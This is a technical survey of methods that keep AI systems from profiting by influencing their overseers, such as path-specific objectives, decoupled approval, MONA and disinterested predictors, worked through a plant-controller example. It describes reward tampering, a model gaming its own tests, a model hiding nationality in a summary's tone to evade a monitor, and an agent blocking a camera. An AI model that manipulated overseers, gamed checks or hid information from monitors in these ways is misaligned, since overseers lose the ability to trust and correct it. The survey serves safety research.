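For the special order, the bounds are 0 and 1, which rule out no possible value. If 90% of plants filled the order under either limit, the bounds would be 0.8 and 1. Because neither bound depends on the limit the action actually causes, designers could train the controller on the lower bound without rewarding it for persuading the overseer, although they might undervalue some good actions.

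Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) studies which experiments would narrow the bounds most. It allows cross-world quantities into the calculation but labels them as assumptions because no trial can measure them. One such assumption is that a treatment never harms anyone.

A similar assumption would settle the reactor example. If the action never cleans a fouled reactor, the model in which it reverses every reactor is impossible, and the score must be 2/3. Engineers may have good physical grounds for believing this, but the trials can't confirm it because they show only how many reactors are clean under each action.

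### Drawing the limit from a distribution

Designers can also switch to an interventional effect, which uses a limit drawn at random from the distribution of default limits instead of the limit this particular overseer would have set by default. The mediation formula then gives the right value by definition, with no cross-world assumption, and the company can measure that value by setting limits with a lottery.

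For the special order, the interventional value is 0.5 in both models. In the reactor example, the drawn limit is strict a third of the time, and the action leaves two thirds of reactors fouled. The order therefore fails with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and the score is 7/9 in both models.

This method loses the connection between each overseer and her plant. In the second model of the special order, each overseer's default limit would have suited her equipment, but a random limit suits it only half the time. Drawing limits from overseers with similar equipment would restore the match. Robins and colleagues see a similar difference in Lok's proposed "organic" interventions, which may reproduce the distribution of the intermediate variable without giving each person the value they would have had.

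Farquhar and colleagues' formal definition keeps the noise the same across the two worlds, but the state and policy baselines they recommend draw the human state from a distribution. A designer who samples that state separately from the plant's other noise is therefore estimating an interventional effect. They acknowledge that their approximations will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that all of them still remove the incentive to control the human state. That is a good reason for a designer whose main concern is the overseer to accept the interventional effect, which is the simpler quantity.

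*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) connects the two approaches. It rewrites cross-world quantities as mixtures of single-world quantities, using a marker related to how individuals would respond. In the special-order example, the marker would show whether an overseer is strict or lax by default. The path-specific value is then half the success rate of strict overseers' plants under a strict limit plus half the success rate of lax overseers' plants under a lax limit. Designers don't automatically know which overseers are strict and which are lax, so they still need extra conditions to identify the value.

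### Splitting the action into parts

Another approach starts from a story Pearl used to explain why direct effects matter. In Robins and colleagues' version, researchers have data on smokers and people who have quit, and want to predict how many heart attacks would occur if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. They assume that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other components of smoke don't affect blood pressure. The predicted rate is then a cross-world quantity, the rate of heart attacks among smokers if their blood pressure were what it would have been without smoking. But a trial can measure it once nicotine-free cigarettes are available.

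Robins and colleagues therefore define effects by dividing a treatment into components that researchers could change separately. They call the effects "separable", a term from Stensrud and colleagues, if data from people exposed to both components or neither are enough to predict what would happen with only one. In the smoking example, this is possible if the distribution of blood pressure does not depend on the other components of smoke and the heart attack rate at a given blood pressure does not depend on nicotine. A trial with all four combinations of nicotine and the other components, each present or absent, can test both conditions.

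The action in the special-order example also has two parts, the new schedule and the glowing reports. The company can adopt the schedule while sending plain reports. If the schedule affects each overseer only through the reports, and the reports affect output only through her limit, each overseer sets her default limit. Half the plants then fill the order in the first model, and all of them do in the second. The experimenters can run the trial that seemed impossible because they can control the schedule and the reports separately. The trial withholds news of the schedule from the people who set the limits, so the company would need another safeguard while it runs.

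If the overseer also inspects the process, the trial measures her response to plain reports combined with a changed process. That may be the value the designers want if they intend to cut only the reporting channel. If they also want to leave out what she learns from inspection, the condition of the process is a recanting witness. Robins and colleagues point out that further interventions on the variables in the graph can't solve that problem. The company could show her readings from a twin reactor running on the default, but the twin might be in a different condition from the one her own reactor would be in under the default, and the trial would then measure an interventional effect again.

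Recent work examines more generally which counterfactual quantities experimenters can sample. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes counterfactual randomisation, a method from a 2025 paper by Raghavan and Bareinboim in which experimenters change the value that selected mechanisms receive while the others receive the original value. A counterfactual distribution is "realizable" if physical operations can produce samples from it that preserve the relationships between different counterfactuals for the same individual.

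This lets experimenters with enough control over the system test some counterfactual questions, but others still require an assumption. For example, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists cross-world independence as a condition in addition to the usual ones about confounding.

### When a learned model uses a proxy

All these methods require an estimate of what the plant would produce under a given limit. If a learned model makes that estimate, its errors can again reward the system for influencing people. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection in 2021 to Everitt and colleagues' proposal to score a recommender on users' original opinions.

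One example is a mobile game in which an AI system chooses an opponent for each new player and earns reward when the player buys items. The system can match the player against a stronger opponent carrying an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides the weapon was the reason, and buys one. To prevent this, the designers hold the player's ranking of the items fixed, scoring each match by the purchases the player would make with the original ranking. They still count changes in purchases that come from what the player learns about the game.

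In the first version, the opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy sword that costs much more and works no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword changes the player's ranking. With the original ranking restored, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword either way, so it gains nothing from the manipulative match.

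In the second version, a flashy mace replaces the flashy sword. Players start learning to use whichever weapon they see, so the mace changes both their ranking and their knowledge of the game. The AI sees only players with sword knowledge and the original ranking, who buy the longsword, and players with mace knowledge and an inflated ranking, who buy the mace. To score the mace match, the AI has to predict what a player with mace knowledge and the original ranking would buy, but it has never seen such a player.

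Two predictors fit the data equally well. One attributes the purchase to the ranking, so restoring the original ranking makes it predict the longsword again, as the designers intended. The other attributes the purchase to the player's knowledge, so restoring the ranking doesn't change its prediction, and the AI keeps matching players against opponents with maces.

Armstrong and Gorman doubt that more data would reliably solve this. The missing combination might appear in data from an unusual player, such as an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on the artist's data. Armstrong and Gorman expect that when the two variables carry information about each other, the manipulation will generally persist or the system will become unpredictable.

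The same thing could happen in the plant. Suppose the purchasing department also reads the controller's reports and orders extra raw material when they are persuasive. In the logs, persuasion always occurs with a lax limit, extra material and an output of 18, while improving the process occurs with a strict limit, normal orders and an output of 13. If a predictor attributes the difference in output to the limit, it predicts an output of 8 for persuasion once the designers assume a strict limit. But if it attributes the difference to the raw material, it still predicts 18, and the controller keeps persuading.

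This problem is separate from the cross-world one. Avin and colleagues' theorem assumes the results of every possible experiment are known, while the AI in the game has data only from the combinations its own actions produce. In the plant, head office could set some limits by lottery, so that the predictor's data also included persuasive reports under a strict limit. But nobody can set an overseer's beliefs by lottery, and the designers may have put her beliefs in Z.

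Everitt, replying for his team, agreed that an agent may still influence a variable it has no incentive to control, especially when the variable is statistically related to the utility. The team had therefore renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because the agent could learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt accepted that there might be some subtleties there.

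Armstrong's answer identifies a real gap, because the theorem about incentives still holds for the graph used for scoring but assumes the equations are correct. In the faulty predictor, "knowledge of the game" also stands in for the player's inflated ranking, so cutting the path through the ranking leaves part of the ranking's effect in place.

Koen Holtman, who had designed similar agents, thought the approach useful but preferred to say that it "suppresses" an incentive. In one of his examples, a recommender suggests up to five posts in a row. A user follows a link to a cat post half the time and to a panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who reads a panda post follows every later panda link. Five panda posts yield 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 1, so a recommender that maximises clicks chooses pandas, while one that ignores the change of opinion chooses cats.

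Holtman also objected that Armstrong and Gorman's graph of the game left out other effects of the match, such as the player's need to replace stolen possessions, and didn't show the connection between knowledge and rankings as an arrow. He suggested holding the player's knowledge at its original value as well, which would partly solve the problem of unlikely combinations. But each variable treated this way makes the system worse at raising purchases. He noted that if designers did this with enough variables, it would be easier to choose opponents at random.

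Holtman also raised a practical difficulty with the original recommender. It needs an accurate model of each user's opinions before any influence, and past clicks are a poor basis for one. Everitt and his co-authors had suggested learning from users who had each seen only one post. Holtman agreed that this would work, but it would leave much less training data and might make the recommendations much worse.

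## Training methods that hold the overseer fixed

Once designers can estimate output under an assumed human state, they can train on it. For each decision, the training program does the following:

1. It draws an action from the controller's current policy.
2. It scores the action with the two simulations described earlier, so that the second, which runs the action, uses the human states recorded in the first, which runs the baseline.
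3. It makes the action more likely if the score was above average and less likely if it was below.
4. It lets the controller act, with the overseer responding as she really would, and starts again from the state that results.

A standard rule for step 3, the policy gradient, changes the policy's parameters w by

Δw = η × (score(a) − average score) × ∇ log π_w(a),

where π_w(a) is the probability of action a and η sets the size of the change. Suppose the plant controller starts by choosing each of its four actions a quarter of the time. On ordinary output, persuasion beats the average of 12.8 by 4.2, more than any other action, so the first updates favour it. With the limit held at its value under plain reporting, persuasion falls 1.8 short of an average of 10.8, and improving the process is the only action well above it.

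The score has to come from the second simulation. Many training algorithms learn from the rewards that actually followed each action, and in the plant, high tonnage would follow persuasive reports. A controller trained on those rewards would learn to persuade, even if the designers had written the objective carefully.

### What the barging agent earned

Farquhar and colleagues calculated each agent's reward in their ice-cream example. The long path gives a reward of 1, and the short path gives 10 once the person blocking it is in the river. Barging the person into the river gives no reward in itself.

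| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average after subtracting 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long path, or the short one after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column, which includes a penalty that the agents never see, represents what the designers want but can't write down in the cases the method is meant for. The ordinary agent earns the highest reward, 10, but has the worst result in that column. The path-specific agent earns only 1 because it gives up the 9 extra units that it couldn't get without moving the person.

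The gap of 0.53 between the third agent's two averages implies that it pushed the person into the river in about one run in twenty. In those runs it then took the short path and collected 10, which is why it averaged more than 1. An agent that took the long path after such a push would incur the same penalty and average about 0.5 in the last column.

The agent's objective gives no credit for the push, so the 1.43 does not mean that the agent had learned to benefit from pushing. But if the designers saw higher rewards in some runs and reinforced every action that led to them, they would teach the agent to barge. The example has only two positions and three actions. It shows how an optimal agent behaves, but is little evidence about what a large neural network would learn.

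In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane (2023) applied path-specific objectives to deception in two simple games. Earlier work had defined deception in structural causal games, which apply causal graphs to game theory. The path-specific method removes the paths that give an agent a reason to deceive. Sahbane also tried "shielding", in which a monitor looks for unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe reference policy. Shielding depends on recognising deceptive policies. The path-specific method doesn't require this, but designers have to know in advance which paths give an agent a reason to deceive.

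### Scoring with a fixed reward function

Several earlier proposals hold the source of the reward fixed without modelling the overseer in full. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can influence the process that computes their reward. In its running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, earning a point for each diamond in a goal area and losing one for each rock. A user can update the reward function, so the reward at step k is R(S_k; Θ_k), where S_k is the state of the grid and Θ_k is the reward function's setting at that step.

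The grid has three rocks and one diamond. If the agent could get the reward function reversed, it could earn up to 3 by collecting rocks instead of 1 by collecting the diamond. Under "current-RF optimisation" (RF stands for reward function), an agent planning at step t judges every future state by the function in force when it plans:

Ordinary objective: Σ_k R(S_k; Θ_k)

Current-RF objective: Σ_k R(S_k; Θ_t)

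Under the current function, a goal area full of rocks is worth −3, so the agent gains nothing by arranging the reversal. Farquhar and colleagues classify this approach as a frozen baseline. Designers need only a copy of the current function, but if that function is wrong, the agent keeps planning with it until someone corrects it. The agent may also have a reason to prevent the correction if it expects its later self to obey it.

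A counterfactual reward function uses the setting that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a default policy π̄:

Counterfactual objective: Σ_k R(S_k; Θ_k(π̄))

This is a policy baseline, so the user's feedback under the default can still improve the function. Designers again have to work out what that feedback would have been.

Under both methods, the agent can still get undeserved reward by corrupting the information that the reward function receives, for example by covering a sensor. In the plant, the controller could miscalibrate the instrument that decides which tonnes pass inspection, without changing the limit or the scoring formula. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own design principles, and argue that designers can combine these with the principles for protecting the reward function so that neither kind of tampering helps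 the agent. Their analysis concerns the training objective and doesn't cover a trained model that ends up pursuing a different goal.

Both methods also rely on the assumption, which fails for the plant's limit, that the reward function affects nothing except the reward.

### Learning what people want without steering the answer

An agent with a frozen reward function can't learn what its overseers want while it plans. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, considered agents that learn their reward function and maximise it at the same time. Such an agent may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or "learn" things that it already knows. It may even choose an option that is worse than an available alternative according to every reward function it might end up with.

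The plant controller could make such a choice if it were uncertain whether the owners cared more about tonnage or emissions. Suppose the overseer will settle the question at a meeting and is equally likely to choose either. The controller expects to earn 10 if she chooses tonnage and 2 if she chooses emissions, for an average of 6. It can also prepare slides in favor of tonnage, which would make her certain to choose it but reduce the controller's earnings by 1 under either goal. Preparing the slides raises its expected earnings from 6 to 9, so it prepares them. If the goal had been fixed from the start, the slides would only have reduced its earnings, from 10 to 9 for tonnage or from 2 to 1 for emissions. The controller prepares them only because they influence which goal it gets.

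Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would rule this out. A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to maximise. It is "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment, such as the contents of a sealed letter that the owners wrote before installing the controller. The controller could choose when to open the letter and read the contents, but it couldn't change them.

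They show that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. For example, the chance that the letter says "tonnage" doesn't depend on anything the controller does, so no action raises the expected chance of getting the easier goal. They also show that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

This method holds fixed what the agent is trying to learn. The difficulty is that the agent can influence the overseer's opinion, because she forms it partly by reading the agent's reports. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this work addresses the problem with a reward function that depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. If the overseer relies on the agent for information, the agent would then be learning from someone who had been left uninformed.

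### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a method that does not require predicting an uninfluenced overseer. At each step, the agent draws two actions from its policy. It carries out the first and asks for an approval score for the second, then uses that score to adjust the probability of the second. The agent maximises each score without looking ahead to later ones.

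Suppose the plant's overseer would honestly rate persuasive reporting at 3 and improving the process at 6. Persuasive reports, however, lead her to add 5 points to any rating she gives. If she rates the action the controller has just taken, persuasive reporting gets 8 and beats improving the process, which gets 6. If the controller instead draws one action to take and separately draws another for her to rate, a persuasive report adds 5 points to whichever action she rates, so persuasive reporting stays 3 points behind.

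The policy gradient shows why this works in general. Let a be the action taken, b the action she rates, V(b) her honest rating and c(a) the bonus that the action taken adds. The expected update is

E[(V(b) + c(a)) ∇ log π(b)] = E[V(b) ∇ log π(b)] + E[c(a)] × E[∇ log π(b)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions sum to one. The bonus therefore makes training noisier but doesn't push the policy in any direction.

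The agent still influences the overseer under this method, so she isn't held fixed, but training gives the agent no benefit from that influence. Farquhar and colleagues describe the method as a policy baseline whose default is the agent's own policy, sampled separately. This makes it similar to Taylor and Olah's rule, in which one draw sets the limit and another determines everything else.

The cancellation fails if the bonus depends on the action she is asked about. If the reports convince her that glossy reports are valuable, she may raise her rating of persuasion to 8 and leave her rating of improving the process at 6. The bonus then has the form c(a, b), and the controller learns to persuade. The same could happen if an overseer came to trust the controller's style of communication. Decoupling therefore protects best against influence that raises every rating equally.

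Uesato and colleagues also tested approval-trained agents that asked about the action they were taking instead of a second, separately drawn action, but were otherwise identical. Comparing the two kinds of agent separates the effect of the second draw from the effect of short-sighted training. Another comparison agent used ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty from a neural network trained on labelled examples to detect tampering. The approval scores came from an idealised agent's neural network, whereas a human would give them in a real task. The experiments therefore can't show how well the method works when the person giving approval has a poor idea of what a good action is.

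### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply approval to the problem of plans that take several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At step i, an ordinary agent maximises its present reward plus the rewards it expects later, discounted by a factor γ:

r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)].

A MONA agent maximises only

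r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She makes that estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to her. In the two-month plant example, persuasion in January paid off because it raised February's score. Under MONA, February's score has no effect on how training treats January's action.

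The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. One reward was a fixed model's rating of the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The other, which had ten times the weight, was the share of tests the program passed. Of the three settings, this one is the closest to an agent influencing its overseer, because the model writes the tests used to judge its own program.

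With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on tests the researchers had held back. The researchers trained ten models with each method. To leave room for improvement, they told the model that it was a bad programmer, which may have affected what it tried during training.

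In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both methods reduced the average penalty to below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1, but the ordinary model still made better decisions than it could have made without knowing nationality.

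The ordinary model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's stayed the same. But the monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still concealed it. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

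The third setting was a grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

All three results depend on calculating approval without using outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by passing the rewritten application to a frozen decision-making model and checking its decision. The model being trained learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text, and the frozen model responded to it. A path-specific objective that simulates later steps with a fixed policy would have the same weakness, unless the designers also excluded effects that pass through what the decision-maker reads.

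The theory behind MONA uses the same path criterion as Proposition 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive over later states and rewards, but does have one over the state its action immediately produces, its immediate reward and the approval it receives. They acknowledge that the agent could therefore gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

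MONA differs from a path-specific objective mainly in which effects it removes. It removes all effects after the current step, whatever variable they pass through, but leaves the overseer's present judgement open to influence. A path-specific objective removes the effects through the overseer at every step and keeps later effects that pass through the plant.

Suppose the limit is strict this month, and the overseer thinks that improving the process is worth 3 more units in future and that persuasive reports are worth nothing. MONA then scores improving the process at 13 + 3 = 16 and persuasion at 8 + 0 = 8. If the persuasive reports instead lead her to credit persuasion with 9 future units, it scores 17, more than improving the process. A path-specific objective would use the judgement she would have made after plain reports, so persuasion would stay at 8. But if the controller had a plan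 for the equipment that would bring gains in six months and that she couldn't understand, the path-specific objective would count the full gain, while MONA would count only what she approved.

A path-specific objective requires designers to model how the overseer would have developed under the baseline, while MONA requires a real overseer with enough foresight to guide the agent. Designers could combine the two methods by scoring each action with the approval the overseer would have given under the baseline, but they would then need both the model and a real overseer with that foresight.

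Even perfect short-sighted training doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid long plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that an agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to earn immediate reward, and then be in a position to exploit the result. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans. A model may also have acquired long-term goals from another part of its training.

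### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

A system that only makes predictions can influence people too. If it forecasts that the plant's overseer will probably relax the limit, she may take this as a sign that relaxing it is reasonable. Training that rewards accurate forecasts could then favour forecasts that help cause the outcomes they predict.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to train a predictor without this incentive. It is part of a design called Scientist AI, in which a predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true and separate, inspectable code decides how to use the answer. Training moves the predictor towards a fixed target, the probability that follows from a broad starting distribution (the prior) and a fixed set of data. Three rules keep the effects of its answers out of training:

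- A deployed answer counts as an intervention. The predictor learns to answer questions such as "What will the overseer do if the system tells her 0.7?", but no training signal flows back through the deployed answer into the predictor.
- Neither the training objective nor the choice between saved versions of the predictor may depend on the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired.
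- If anyone later observes the consequences, they can enter only a new dataset for a new training run, as ordinary records.

The first rule serves the same purpose as intervening on the limit in a path-specific objective. Announcing 0.7 may change what the overseer does next, but the predictor must not treat the announcement as evidence about what has already happened.

Unlike a path-specific objective, this method lets the predictor take full account of effects through people. The predictor can forecast exactly how an answer would change the overseer's mind, but training does not reward it for causing that change.

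The paper turns this idea into a mathematical property called consequence-invariance. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such relabelling and every question about y given x that the predictor can answer both before and after relabelling. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the predictions. Swapping left and right is a valid relabelling. A predictor that pulled the point towards +5 from both sides would break the symmetry, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't do that. It could still pull the point towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

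The protection therefore depends on how symmetric the prior is. If a strict limit is far more likely than a lax one, swapping the two changes the prior, so the property doesn't apply to that swap. It may still apply to finer relabellings, such as permutations of the random events behind her decision. Bengio and colleagues also say the property is hard to check by observing a predictor's answers.

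They prove that the ideal target is consequence-invariant. Their main theorem concerns predictors that haven't reached it. They consider a specified harm, such as a system escaping human oversight, and a guardrail that withholds any answer predicted to raise the chance of that harm too much. A predictor is "dangerous" if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of the harm above a chosen threshold. The theorem then bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any step:

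P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous predictors in a group. The proof applies both limits to each group and adds up the results. It is short because it assumes that C exists, so the safety claim depends on whether C and R are small.

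Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot would cause serious harm only by wrongly approving 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the number is only illustrative.

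Independence would be a poor assumption for a neural network, because it uses the same parameters to answer every question. If a predictor underestimates the risk of soothing language, that one flaw could make it approve thousands of harmful replies. The argument that C is small is also incomplete. Removing the reward for harmful consequences removes the obvious reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but training could still favour them by accident. Nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

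The safety case also requires that the ideal predictor be safe behind the guardrail and that nobody have chosen the data to steer its answers. The design relies on software that separates facts from things people have said, and the paper gives requirements for that software but no finished algorithm.

One opening for influence remains after training. The deployed answer q should still be correct once people have reacted to it:

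q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

If several values of q satisfy this equation, something has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to explicit, audited rules outside the predictor. These rules may prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a system could learn to exploit any such choice. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors react to the forecast, so announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. He proposes that the system report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that it has no choice to make.

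He also objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, since the person asking will read it. This is a serious fault in a forecast, because the answer describes a situation that won't occur. A path-specific objective deliberately makes a similar assumption, but uses it to score an action, not to forecast what the overseer will do.

In the plant, a disinterested predictor could check the controller's reports by estimating how likely each one is to mislead the overseer. The predictor's objective would not favour a strict or a lax limit. The controller would still need its own objective, and if that objective rewarded ordinary output, training would favour any persuasive report the predictor missed.

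## Checking what influence on overseers remains

The plant's owners will want to know how much the finished controller still influences the overseer. The scoring program might mistakenly reward influence, or the trained controller might optimize something other than its score. Even if the score is sound and the controller optimizes it, the overseer might change. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a proof about the score can't show what a neural network has learned, and showing that it learned what its designers intended doesn't rule out effects on the overseer.

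### What a proof about the score can cover

The training program calculates the score in a planning model, the set of equations it uses to simulate the plant. The overseer appears in this model twice. One variable, Z̄, is the human state recorded in the baseline run, and the other, Z, is the state that would really follow from the action. The score gives no incentive to control either one if two conditions hold:

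- No directed path leads from the action to Z̄.
- No directed path leads from Z to the utility.

Together they exclude every path from the action to the utility through the human state. The path criterion of Everitt and colleagues implies that no choice of equations can then produce an instrumental control incentive over that state. A verifier can check that no such path exists by listing every variable the action can affect and every variable that can affect the utility, then confirming that neither Z nor Z̄ is on both lists. A computer can do this quickly even for a very large graph.

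Making sure the graph matches the program is harder. Suppose the program uses the recorded limits to simulate the reactors but gets the shipment tonnage from the plant's real sales ledger. Real shipments depend on the real limit, so the graph should contain the path A → Z → shipments → U. Or suppose the program passes the real limit, instead of the recorded one, to the controller's later decisions. That opens the path A → Z → A₁ → U. A verifier will find both paths, but only if whoever drew the graph included them.

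In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the safety specification could be that no such path exists, with the planning model as the world model. This is much easier to verify than a specification about what will happen in the real plant, because the designers wrote the planning model themselves. But Dalrymple and colleagues describe a general approach and don't verify this property for any system.

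*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a related guarantee for "shutdown games", in which a human can tell an AI system to stop. The system is guaranteed not to harm the human if it is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant. A controller that wore down its overseer with paperwork could remain obedient and cautious, but the guarantee would no longer hold once she stopped paying attention.

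### Changing how the overseer responds

A second check runs the scoring program. Let g be the rule for how the overseer responds to the controller, as in Z = g(A, ε). The designers hold the baseline states fixed at Z̄ = g(ā, ε), replace g with a different rule, g′, everywhere else in the model, and recalculate the scores.

If the program is correct, nothing changes. Every equation that needs the human state uses the recorded one, so the score of action a is

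E[U(a, Z̄)],

and g no longer appears in it. The score of every action must therefore be the same under g and g′, and so must the best action. If the best action changes, the overseer's response is entering the calculation by some other route.

In the plant example, g could be the overseer who relaxes the limit after nine in ten persuasive reports, and g′ could be an overseer whom persuasion doesn't affect.

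| Action | Ordinary output, persuadable overseer | Ordinary output, unaffected overseer | Path-specific score, either overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report plainly | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Improve the process | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Persuade | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Build spare capacity | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Ordinary output fails the test because the best action changes from persuading to improving the process. The path-specific score passes.

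The designers have to keep the recorded states fixed, or the test will raise false alarms. Suppose they replaced the overseer with someone who relaxes the limit 60% of the time even after plain reports, and recalculated the baseline for her. Building spare capacity would then score 20.8 and improving the process 19. The best action would change, although the controller still couldn't gain by influencing her.

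They should also compare all the scores, not just the best action. Suppose a bug mixes a fraction w of ordinary output into the path-specific score. Persuasion then scores 9 + 8w with the persuadable overseer, which stays below 14 until w passes 5/8. Comparing only the best actions would miss any smaller leak that the scores would reveal.

The test is close to a question that the philosophers' literature on intention also asks.

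*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, cites Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's thought experiment, which considers whether the agent would act differently if its decision did not influence the variable. The paper defines the instrumental control incentive with a different thought experiment, in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy affects utility. Both thought experiments lead to the same condition on the graph.

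They can disagree for a particular set of numbers, though. If persuasion raised the chance of a lax limit only to 0.5, its ordinary output would be 13, and improving the process would be best with either overseer, even though the incentive would still be there. Designers should therefore also try exaggerated responses, such as an overseer who always relaxes the limit when the reports are persuasive.

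### Mistakes that pass both checks

Both checks depend on the designers correctly identifying where the overseer affects the plant. Suppose she also decides how strict the product inspections are, but the designers treat the pass rate as a property of the machinery. They estimate it from old logs, in which it rises after persuasive reports because she relaxed the inspections. In their model, persuasion therefore appears to improve the process. The graph shows only the permitted path A → S → U, and changing how she sets the limit doesn't alter any score, so the controller passes both checks even though it still has an incentive to persuade her.

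A variable can also be a proxy for the human state when no arrow is missing from the causal diagram, as happened with the AI system that kept matching players against opponents with maces. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) warns that the absence of an incentive over one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, researchers still lack a full formal understanding of when this happens.

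The path criterion can also miss an incentive when an agent is trained on learned scores. In actor-critic training, a common method, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor is trained to get high scores, and the critic is trained to predict the real reward. In the actor's own graph, the path from the action to the critic's score doesn't pass through the state of the world, so by the path criterion the actor has no incentive to control that state. But Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that the actor behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward.

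If the plant's critic learns from real output, it will give persuasion a score of 17. A verifier that examines only the controller will find no path through the overseer. To catch the problem, the designers need to include the critic's training in the graph, or retrain the critic each time they change the overseer's response in the second check. If persuasion didn't affect the overseer, the retrained critic would give it a score of 9, which would show that the original score included persuasion's effect on the overseer.

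Finally, neither check can show that the assumed overseer resembles the real one. If the designers' model overstates the chance of a lax limit after plain reports, the controller may build spare capacity that it can't use. Both checks still pass, because the controller has no incentive to influence the overseer. The designers can at least test this part of the model by sending plain reports at some plants and recording which limits the overseers set.

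### What the trained controller has learned

Incentive results describe policies that are optimal for a stated objective. Carey, Langlois and colleagues say that incentive analysis can imperfectly predict an agent's behaviour without knowledge of how the agent works, by assuming that it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Farquhar and colleagues likewise use a definition of intention based on incentives because it applies to any kind of agent. In exchange for this generality, the analysis has to take the goal as given. Training adjusts a network until its actions score well, and more than one goal can produce those actions.

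Suppose improving the process impresses the overseer and so raises the chance of a lax limit from 0.1 to 0.6. Suppose also that the designers train the controller in a simulator where it can send only standard reports. A controller that pursues the path-specific score will improve the process. A controller that has learned to get the limit relaxed by any available means will also improve the process, because nothing else in the simulator works as well. The two behave identically and earn the same scores, so training on those scores won't select one over the other.

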